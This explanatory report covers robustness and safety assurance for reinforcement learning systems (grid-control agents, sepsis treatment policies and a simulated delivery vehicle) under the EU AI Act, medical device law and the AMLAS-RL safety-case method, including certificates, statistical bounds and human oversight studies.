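Article 15 does not specify which perturbations a system must withstand. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy and robustness that the provider tested, but neither article sets a method for measuring robustness. A hospital could therefore read a statement about robustness without learning how large a sensor error the system tolerates. A robustness certificate or a runtime monitor that catches bad actions could count as evidence.

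A general law could hardly set one limit for both blood pressure and power flows, but leaving the limit open means the provider or an assessor has to choose it. Accuracy is also hard to define for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, because there is often no list of correct actions to compare its actions with.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions. It distinguishes adversarial changes from natural ones, such as a shift in the data a system receives. Article 15 covers errors and attacks in separate paragraphs, and the results for the simulated robot Ant suggest that providers should also test for them separately.

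### Training an agent to run a grid

RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, has organised competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network since 2019. In its simulator, Grid2Op, an agent receives the flow on every line at five-minute intervals. It can switch lines on or off, change generators' output or rearrange the connections inside a substation. Rearranging connections costs almost nothing, but a substation that connects a total of ten lines, generators and consumers to two shared conductors has 2⁹ = 512 possible arrangements.

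Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, together carry 210 MW to a city, or 70 MW each. If one fails, the other two carry 105 MW each, and in the simulator they disconnect after three overloaded steps. This gives the agent about 15 minutes to redirect power before the city loses it.

*Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that won both tracks of the 2020 competition. The agent's policy proposes a short list of actions, and a search program simulates each one before choosing. This resembles runtime assurance, but simulating the next five minutes cannot show that the grid will still be recoverable afterwards.

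One track tested robustness on a grid with 59 lines. An opponent disconnected one of ten lines about once a day, for four hours at a time. An agent scored 0 for doing no better than inaction, 80 for getting through every test week without a blackout, and up to 100 if it also cut costs. The winner scored 59 and the runner-up 47, so even the winner had blackouts. By the rule of three, a perfect record over all 24 test weeks still could not rule out a failure rate of up to about 12% per week.

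That opponent disconnected power lines at random. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an attacker to choose which lines to disconnect and found that several competition-winning agents were vulnerable to it. Training agents against this attacker made them more robust, but in other tasks, attackers developed later have often beaten such defences.

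### Failed lines and false readings

Grid operators already plan for a defined set of perturbations. Under the *N−1 rule*, the grid must stay within its limits after losing any single component. On a grid with 59 lines, a program can simulate all 59 single-line failures, or all 1,711 pairs. This covers every case in the set for one moment and one planned action, so it is as good as a certificate if the simulator is accurate.

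False readings are harder to list. If an agent acts only when a line is above 95% of its limit, an attacker can keep it idle by making 105 MW look like 93 MW. A simple check would expose this, because two lines carrying 93 MW each cannot supply a city using 210 MW. But *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that an attacker who knows the grid's layout can alter several readings together so that they pass the standard consistency check.

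The Grid2Op simulator calculates the steady power flow at each five-minute step, so an agent trained in it gets no experience of cascades that happen within seconds. In one such cascade on 28 April 2025, high voltages disconnected generators, and nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power.

AI4REALNET, an EU research project whose partners include RTE and the Dutch-German operator TenneT, is developing AI assistants for control-room staff. It also uses the Grid2Op simulator, which lets researchers study how operators work with an agent without risking a blackout. Such studies cannot show whether the agent would handle dangers the simulator omits.

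### Learning sepsis treatment from old records

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that can make blood pressure collapse. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. An agent cannot learn by trial and error on patients, so researchers train it on records of past treatment.

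Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) did this in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*:

1. They took about 17,000 intensive care admissions and divided each into four-hour steps.
2. They used 48 measurements, such as blood pressure and age, to sort patients' conditions into 750 groups.
3. They divided the doses of fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions.
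4. They estimated how each action moved patients between groups, and gave a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death.
5. They calculated the action with the highest expected reward for each group.

They then tested the policy on about 79,000 admissions from other hospitals. Deaths were least common among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the policy's recommendations.

A robustness certificate for this policy is easy to calculate, because a patient belongs to the group with the nearest centre. Let d₁ be the distance to that centre, d₂ the distance to the centre of a group with a different recommended dose, and D the distance between the two centres. The patient cannot move into the second group unless the measurements change by at least

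(d₂² − d₁²)/(2D)

The smallest such value over all groups with a different dose is a guaranteed radius. If d₁ = 3, d₂ = 3.2 and D = 2, all in standard deviations, the radius is 0.31 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of blood pressure is 15 mmHg, an error of up to 4.6 mmHg in that reading alone cannot change the dose, but the certificate is not evidence that the dose is right.

### What critics said about the sepsis policy

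*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) sets out the main difficulties, one of which is that doctors may act on information missing from the records. If they give more vasopressors to patients who look worse than their measurements suggest, the drugs will appear more harmful than they are. The low death rate among patients whose treatment matched the policy could be misleading for a similar reason, because patients with routine illness may both receive typical doses and survive more often.

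The records also contain few cases that show what would happen if doctors followed the policy throughout. The usual evaluation method gives the most weight to patients whose doctors made the same choices as the policy. Each patient's treatment involves 18 decisions over 72 hours. If doctors agreed with the policy 80% of the time, independently at each step, only 1.8% of patients, or about 61 of the 3,400 held out, would have treatment that matched it throughout. With 50% agreement, there would probably be none.

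The researchers also built 500 candidate policies and kept the one that scored best on held-out patients. Choosing the top scorer favours policies that did well by chance, although data from the second set of hospitals provided a separate check.

Festor and colleagues (2022) later addressed safety more directly in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, working with clinical experts to define four kinds of hazardous decision. The policy recommended three of the four less often than doctors had made them, and the difference for the fourth was not statistically significant. The team then changed the reward to discourage these hazards and trained a safer version. An assessor can check a rule such as "do not withhold vasopressors at very low blood pressure" without deciding which dose is best.

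### When to start vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, published in JAMA, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of whether and when to add vasopressin for patients in septic shock, who usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. They trained a policy on data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and validated it on three external datasets with 10,217 patients from 227 American hospitals.

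The policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients in the validation data, while doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. When doctors' actions matched the policy's recommendations, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower. For a patient with a 40% risk of death, that would mean a risk of about 35%.

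Asking only whether and when to start vasopressin makes the records more useful because there are far fewer possible treatment patterns. Over 120 hourly decisions, a doctor can start the drug at any of 120 times or never, which gives 121 patterns. The earlier policy chose among 25 actions 18 times, which gives about 10²⁵ patterns.

Missing information could still explain the lower death rate. *Vasopressin versus Norepinephrine Infusion in Patients with Septic Shock* (Russell, Walley and colleagues, 2008) reported a randomised trial of 778 patients, with death rates of 35.4% on vasopressin and 39.3% on norepinephrine, a difference that could have been chance. That trial did not test the new rule, which often starts vasopressin earlier. A randomised trial of the rule itself would be much better evidence than more analysis of old records.

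### Who assesses each system

The AI Act lists safety components used in supplying electricity among its high-risk systems. An agent that prevents overloads fits this description. One that only reduces energy losses can fit it too, because a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, and a bad switching decision can cause a blackout. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, excludes systems used solely for performance optimisation, but only if that optimisation has no bearing on safety.

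The grid agent's provider can carry out the conformity assessment itself. Of the uses the Act lists directly, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can currently require assessment by an outside body. A provider may also conclude that its system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, but must then document its reasoning and register the system.

Under medical device law, software that informs treatment decisions usually belongs to class IIa or higher, and to class III if a wrong decision could cause death. A notified body must assess devices in these classes, and its assessment then covers compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act.

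| System | How Article 15 reaches it | Who assesses it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-control agent | Directly | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Sepsis treatment adviser | Directly, through the medical device assessment | Usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Robot or other machine | Through requirements the Commission must add to machinery law | The maker or a notified body, depending on the machine | By 2 August 2028 |
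| Car or aircraft | Through future vehicle and aviation rules | Vehicle or aviation authorities | Depends on those rules |

This arrangement does not match the scale of the possible harm, since a blackout can affect millions of people while a bad dose affects one patient at a time. A practical argument for it is that medical notified bodies already exist and grid operators have their own regulators. But a provider with a commercial interest in its agent should not be the only judge of whether it tested the agent against strong enough attacks.

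Outside assessment has limits too. In its 2025 proposal to reform medical device law, the European Commission counted 51 notified bodies for devices and described their capacity as limited. A body used to checking clinical trials would need different skills to judge whether an attacker had searched a policy's inputs thoroughly.

### Cars, aircraft and machinery

The Act divides existing product laws into two lists, Section A and Section B. Article 15 applies directly to high-risk systems under the laws in Section A, which include medical device law. Section B contains the laws on cars and aircraft, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to systems under them. EU lawmakers limited the Act's application to these products because authorities already approve them and a second procedure would overlap with the first.

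When the Commission writes new vehicle or aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take Article 15 and the Act's other technical requirements into account, but it does not have to copy them. The 2026 amendment extended this duty to more parts of aviation law. The European Parliament and Council expect the laws in Section B to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

The amendment also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission has a firmer duty for machinery, because it must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give a consistent level of protection. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

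### Later dates, and an unsettled place for medical devices

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. It postponed the high-risk requirements for grid agents from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they postponed the requirements because standards and national preparations were late.

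If a provider sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting Article 15 until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy treatment software in 2029 that meets only medical device law. If retraining a policy counts as a significant design change, a provider might have to leave even a weak policy alone to keep this exemption.

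Medical devices stayed in Section A. MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, reports that the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into product law, but the Council wanted to keep both sets of rules and prevailed. The amendment still lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including Article 15, where device law already protects people equally well. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

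The dispute has moved to the reform of medical device law. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission's proposal of December 2025 would put devices in Section B, so that most of the AI Act would no longer apply to them. The Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. Parliament and Council still have to agree on a final text.

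Supporters want manufacturers to deal with one procedure instead of two. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), which opposed a similar plan earlier in the year, objects that devices would still be labelled "high-risk" without meaningful high-risk obligations. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warns that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could endanger patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable for treatment policies, where errors are hard to spot. If the reform passes before August 2028, Article 15 may never apply directly to a sepsis adviser.

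### The missing robustness standard

Providers will look to *harmonised standards* to find out what "appropriate" means. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers, once the Commission has reviewed the standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on accuracy, robustness and several other topics.

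CEN and CENELEC had completed their quality management standard, EN 18286, by December 2026. It has counted as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers a company's procedures, so following it would not show how a grid agent responds to false readings. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists no robustness standard among the major published ones.

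The draft on cybersecurity has been open to national comments since May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as its publication date. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the comment stage goes well. They will then deal with any comments in the next version, so the first robustness standard could appear with weaknesses that experts have already pointed out.

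An international standard already describes how to use proofs for this purpose. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods to neural networks. It covers four properties, which a dosing policy can illustrate:

- *Stability*: whether the recommended dose stays the same for every blood pressure reading in a stated range.
- *Sensitivity*: how much the dose can change over that range.
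- *Relevance*: which inputs affect the dose most.
- *Reachability*: which states the agent can reach in its environment, such as whether its doses could lead to dangerously high pressure.

Reachability is the most useful property for reinforcement learning because it concerns the closed loop, but it is also the hardest to prove in medical dosing, since nobody has an exact model of how a patient responds. Users of the standard choose the range of inputs and the acceptable result themselves, and following it does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A provider could still use it to organise evidence for Article 15.

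### Whether human oversight is enough

An agent's policy may need a certificate even when doctors or grid operators can reject its advice. The AI Act requires human oversight in addition to compliance with Article 15, and experiments show that people catch some errors much better than others.

In *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward. Most of the doctors promptly rejected unsafe treatment advice from an AI, and many asked to speak to a senior colleague. A few accepted it after an experimenter playing a nurse encouraged them to. This is good evidence that doctors stop many obvious errors, though they may be more alert in a simulation than on a night shift.

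Less obvious errors are a bigger problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays with a suggested risk category and told them it came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

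Explanations may not solve this. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses. AI suggestions changed their prescriptions, but adding a simple explanation did not change them further.

People also reject good advice. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were unimportant, but doctors who get used to dismissing alerts may dismiss important ones too.

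Deciding whether to accept a recommendation is especially difficult with treatment policies. The vasopressin policy recommended the drug for almost three times as many patients as doctors had treated with it. A doctor who rejected every unusual recommendation would lose most of the policy's possible benefit, but accepting them all would provide no protection. One patient's recovery or death rarely shows whether the advice was right. A grid operator can at least simulate a proposed switch before making it, if there is time and the data are correct.

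Wrong data can mislead the doctor as well as the policy. Intensive care staff often measure blood pressure with a sensor placed at the height of the patient's heart. If the sensor is 10 cm too low, it reads about 7.5 mmHg too high, so a true pressure of 60 appears as about 67. Doctors commonly aim for at least 65, so both the doctor and the policy could conclude that the patient needs no more vasopressor. This error is larger than the 4.6 mmHg that the certificate in the earlier example covers. If that limit were calculated before use, the hospital would know that it has to check the sensor's height before relying on the policy's advice.

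## A worked safety case for a reinforcement learning vehicle

UL 4600 and the UN's new driving rules rely on safety cases, but neither gives a step-by-step method for arguing that a policy trained by reinforcement learning is safe. Researchers at the University of York in England have published one, called AMLAS-RL, and applied it to a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle appeared to meet its requirements in general tests but failed to meet them when it started close to an obstacle.

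### A method designed for labelled data

AMLAS-RL adapts an earlier method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of a written argument, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage after a bad result.

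In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) draw this argument as a tree. The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements. Narrower claims support it, and each branch ends in evidence such as a test report.

The York team designed AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, and Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a network that finds stop signs. The network must detect a sign in 95% of camera frames taken within 80 m of it. Engineers translate this requirement into a standard accuracy score, then collect separate sets of labelled images for training, internal testing and verification. Every image has a correct answer, so the engineers can count the network's mistakes.

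A policy that drives a vehicle has no such answers, so Imrie and colleagues keep the six stages but change what developers produce in some of them.

### The six stages

The delivery vehicle has two separately driven wheels. It must reach a goal in an area with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, where a hazard such as radiation could damage the cargo. Its policy receives 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the zones and the obstacle. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep.

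**Stage 1, scoping,** is the same as in AMLAS. A hazard study leads to three requirements:

- The vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 60%.
- It spends no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

These limits are lenient because the vehicle is only an example. A real operator would be unlikely to accept a collision in one of every ten deliveries, especially since recovering a damaged vehicle puts staff at risk.

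**Stage 2, safety requirements,** involves less translation of the vehicle's requirements than it did for the stop sign network. The policy controls the whole vehicle, so the vehicle's requirements are also the policy's. Developers still need to identify requirements that conflict with the task. For example, the shortest route may cross an unsafe zone.

**Stage 3, data management,** changes most. AMLAS-RL replaces the three sets of data with plans for training, internal testing and verification. It applies the AMLAS criteria for data (relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness) to the simulator and the situations it generates. An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers so they cannot tune the policy to pass.

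In **stage 4, training,** the vehicle earns points for getting closer to the goal. It loses 0.1 points for each timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The penalty is the same for the 21st timestep in a zone as for the first, so the reward does not reflect the limit of 20. The developers trained the policy for an initial 500 episodes, with every object placed at random, and then ran 1,000 internal trials.

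**Stage 5, verification,** used 500 more random trials, 250 trials that started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle, and a mathematical model built from another 5,000 trials.

**Stage 6, deployment,** would test the policy as part of the whole delivery system. AMLAS requires a log of the model's output when something fails. AMLAS-RL adds the sequence of states leading up to the failure, because the mistake that causes a crash may come many steps earlier. Imrie and colleagues suggest adding a shield if the log shows dangerous actions. They would also look for odd behavior that the reward permits but that might damage the cargo, such as always driving in reverse. Because of its results in stage 5, the vehicle did not reach this stage.

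### The failure near the obstacle

| Test | Trials | Reached the goal | Average timesteps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal trials | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| General verification | 500 | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Model checking | 5,000 | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |
| Starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle cannot meet the requirements for success and unsafe zones when it starts near the obstacle. They advise going back to stage 3 to reconsider the three plans.

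The general trials did not reveal this because few of them started near the obstacle. If the area were 3 m square, a ring between 0.2 and 0.3 m from the obstacle would cover about 1.7% of it. About nine of the 500 random trials would then have started in the ring, raising the average time in unsafe zones by only 0.14 timesteps. The overall average would reach 20 timesteps only if more than half of all missions started there.

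The model checking had the same weakness. The verification team reduced each moment of a mission to a few facts: whether the vehicle was in a zone, had crashed or had arrived, its remaining energy, and its distances from the obstacle and the zones. They used the 5,000 trials to estimate how often one state led to another. A program called PRISM then calculated the chances of success and collision. That calculation is exact for the model, but the model describes missions with random starts, so the results are again averages over those starts.

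The team could have used PRISM to check missions that begin near the obstacle, since the model includes the vehicle's distance from it. But the model leaves out the vehicle's heading and its distance from the goal, so it would treat a vehicle driving towards the obstacle much like one driving away. The check might still have missed the problem.

The results also suggest a fault that none of the three requirements describes. About 32% of the internal trials ended with neither arrival nor collision, which means the vehicle ran out of energy after 250 timesteps. Successful vehicles had 161 units of energy left on average, so they had taken only about 89 timesteps. Many of the vehicles that ran out were therefore probably stuck or driving in circles, rather than slightly too slow.

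### What 602 successes establish

A score of 60.2% in 1,000 trials does not show that the true success rate is at least 60%. The usual approximation for a one-sided 95% lower bound is

0.602 − 1.645 × √(0.602 × 0.398/1,000) ≈ 0.577

The true rate could therefore plausibly be as low as 57.7%. A policy with a true rate of 59% would score 60% or more in over a quarter of such tests. Even a measured rate of 60.4% in 5,000 trials gives a lower bound of 59.3%.

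If the score stayed at 60.2%, the developers would need about 162,000 trials to bring the lower bound up to 60%. With a score of 62%, they would need only about 1,600. Improving the policy is therefore probably a better use of time than testing it for longer.

The same caution applies to the failure near the obstacle. The vehicle succeeded in 144 of those 250 trials, which gives an upper bound of about 62.7% on the success rate, so the test does not establish that the true rate there is below 60%. The collision result is clearer because the upper bound from the internal trials is about 9%, which is within the limit, although the bound for starts near the obstacle is just over 10%.

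The time spent in unsafe zones needs a different check. The requirement sets a maximum for each mission, but Imrie and colleagues report averages. If three-quarters of missions spent 5 timesteps in the zones and the rest spent 49, the average would be 16, but a quarter of the missions would still break the limit of 20. An average of 23.48 does prove that at least one mission broke it. The developers recorded the time for every mission, so they could have counted the violations. They would also need to state how many violations are acceptable, because no number of trials can show that a violation will never happen.

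*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot safety research, separates formal, statistical and empirical evidence and discusses which claim each kind supports. By its definitions, the percentages in the table are empirical evidence. Adding confidence bounds would make them statistical evidence and show that the success requirement is still unproven.

### Formulas that require collisions

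The model-checking formulas printed in the paper swap two labels. They define outcome 2 as a collision and outcome 3 as reaching the goal, then require outcome 2 in at least 60% of missions and outcome 3 in at most 10%, so a vehicle that crashed in most missions could pass. The reported results have the right labels, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formulas.

The printed reward formula has a similar error. It subtracts −10 for a collision, which adds 10 points to the reward. The vehicle's low collision rate suggests that the software used the correct sign. The internal collision rate of 7.56% must also be wrong, because it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials.

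Such slips are easy to make, and they matter a great deal in formal verification because a model checker tests only the formula it is given. A correct proof of the wrong formula is not evidence of safety, so somebody has to compare each formula with the requirement it is meant to express.

### Where a robustness certificate fits

AMLAS has a place for this comparison. At the verification stage, the argument can have one branch for tests and another for formal proofs. According to Paterson and colleagues, the formal branch needs three things:

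- a proof that the stated property holds for the trained model;
- evidence that the mathematical model represents the trained model and its surroundings well enough;
- a justification that the property expresses what the safety requirement intends.

Suppose a robustness certificate proves that the policy never drives forward when the obstacle is less than 15 cm ahead, even if every range reading is wrong by up to 2 cm. The safety case would still need evidence for several other claims.

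| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The policy does not drive forward in the stated situations | Robustness certificate |
| Range errors stay within 2 cm | Measurements of the real sensors |
| Not driving forward at 15 cm prevents a collision | Measured stopping distance, including delays |
| The certified network is the one on the vehicle | Verification after conversion for the vehicle's computer |
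| The vehicle reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions | Enough trials to give a lower bound of 60% |
| The vehicle spends at most 20 timesteps in unsafe zones | A count of violations in trials, or a proof about whole missions |

The certificate would support the collision requirement, but it would not have revealed the failure near the obstacle. In those trials, the vehicle spent too long in the unsafe zones even though its sensors were accurate.

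Certificates for whole missions also depend on the policy performing well when its readings are correct. The policy smoothing formula described earlier gives a minimum success rate when an attacker falsifies the readings. If the attacker's total budget is half the standard deviation of the added noise, guaranteeing 60% success requires a success rate of at least 77% without an attack. Guaranteeing a collision rate below 10% under the same attack requires a rate below 3.7% without one. This policy's success rate is well below 77%, and its collision rate is probably above 3.7%.

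Paterson and colleagues point out that a small change in pixel values may have no clear physical meaning. Their example gives the perturbation set a physical meaning by certifying the stop sign network against increasing levels of simulated fog. Engineers could then compare the certified level with the fog expected on the road. The proof would still cover only the images in the verification set.

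To make that comparison, engineers need to know which conditions the system will meet. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build the operational design domain from recorded conditions. Each record gives nearby conditions a score between 0 and 1, which falls with distance. The scores from all records combine as

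1 − (1 − score₁) × (1 − score₂) × …

Two records that each give a condition a score of 0.5 therefore give it 0.75 together. The condition belongs to the domain if its combined score passes a threshold. Engineers can compare the resulting region with a certificate, but repeated records of the same condition do not affect the region, so the delivery vehicle's rare starts near the obstacle could count as part of the domain even though the developers had hardly tested them.

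A certificate also applies only to the network that the engineers analysed. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends listing every hazard and marking those whose control relies on the learned policy. If developers retrain the policy, they can see which parts of the safety case may need new evidence. The paper also recommends basing the decision to release a robot on its complete configuration, including its cameras, software and layout.

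### Two earlier safety arguments

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, proposed an argument for systems that keep learning while in use. The top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, rests on four others:

1. The system's current configuration is safe.
2. It can change its behaviour without creating new hazards.
3. If it cannot do so, it can move safely into a fail-safe state.
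4. That state is safe.

Bragg and Habli left the evidence for these claims to later work. AMLAS-RL is more practical because it specifies which tests and records developers should produce. The claim about changing behaviour matters less for a frozen policy, but the two claims about failing safely still apply, and the delivery vehicle has no backup controller to support them. Stopping would not be enough, because a vehicle that stops inside an unsafe zone still exposes its cargo.

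Bragg and Habli also want monitors that detect warning signs before an accident. A monitor on the delivery vehicle could hand control to a backup after 15 timesteps in the zones. The developers would then have to show that the backup can always leave a zone within the remaining five timesteps.

A later safety case, in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024), uses real hardware and covers a policy that other researchers had trained. The policy drives a Quanser QCar, a small model car, through a crossroads without traffic lights while up to three other cars behave cautiously or aggressively. One requirement is that it avoids collisions at least 96% of the time.

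The car was already trained and running, so Sivakumar applied only the stages for scoping, requirements and deployment. That leaves out verification, which exposed the delivery vehicle's problem. Setting requirements after the tests also makes it easy to choose figures that the system already meets.

Sivakumar's main evidence is that the cars crossed safely in four scenarios from the original study. The safety case uses these results twice, to validate the requirements and to show that the policy works once installed. If the four scenarios were independent trials, the collision rate could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. Supporting the 96% requirement would take about 75 trials without a collision.

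Doctors and engineers had also used AMLAS for a policy trained by reinforcement learning before AMLAS-RL existed. Paterson and colleagues report that Festor and colleagues followed the method in their study of hazardous sepsis treatment, described in the previous section. The hardest part was defining the scope and safety requirements, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counts as unsafe treatment.

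### A robot arm in a mock glovebox

The York team has demonstrated its approach on a physical robot arm. The University of York's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning* (2025) describes an arm trained by reinforcement learning that identifies, picks up and moves objects in a mock glovebox. Workers at nuclear sites use gloveboxes, which are sealed chambers with built-in gloves, to handle radioactive material. The team showed its progress to regulators and industry in January 2025, six months before it published AMLAS-RL.

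In *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning*, Imrie and Stefanakos (2025) explain that the team trained the arm in a simulated copy of the glovebox. The real glovebox has two depth cameras, 3D-printed "fuel pellets" and a transparent wall that can cause visual problems. The safety requirements include sorting objects correctly, handling them safely and keeping the glovebox intact. The team gave live demonstrations, but neither account reports how often the arm succeeded or failed. The accounts therefore show that engineers can apply the method to real equipment, but provide little evidence about how safe the arm is.

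Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the delivery task with a physical robot, such as the four-wheeled Husky. In the published example, they assume that the simulator reproduces the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. For a real robot, they would have to measure how far its range readings and movements differ from the simulated ones, and they could also use those measurements to define the perturbation set for a certificate.
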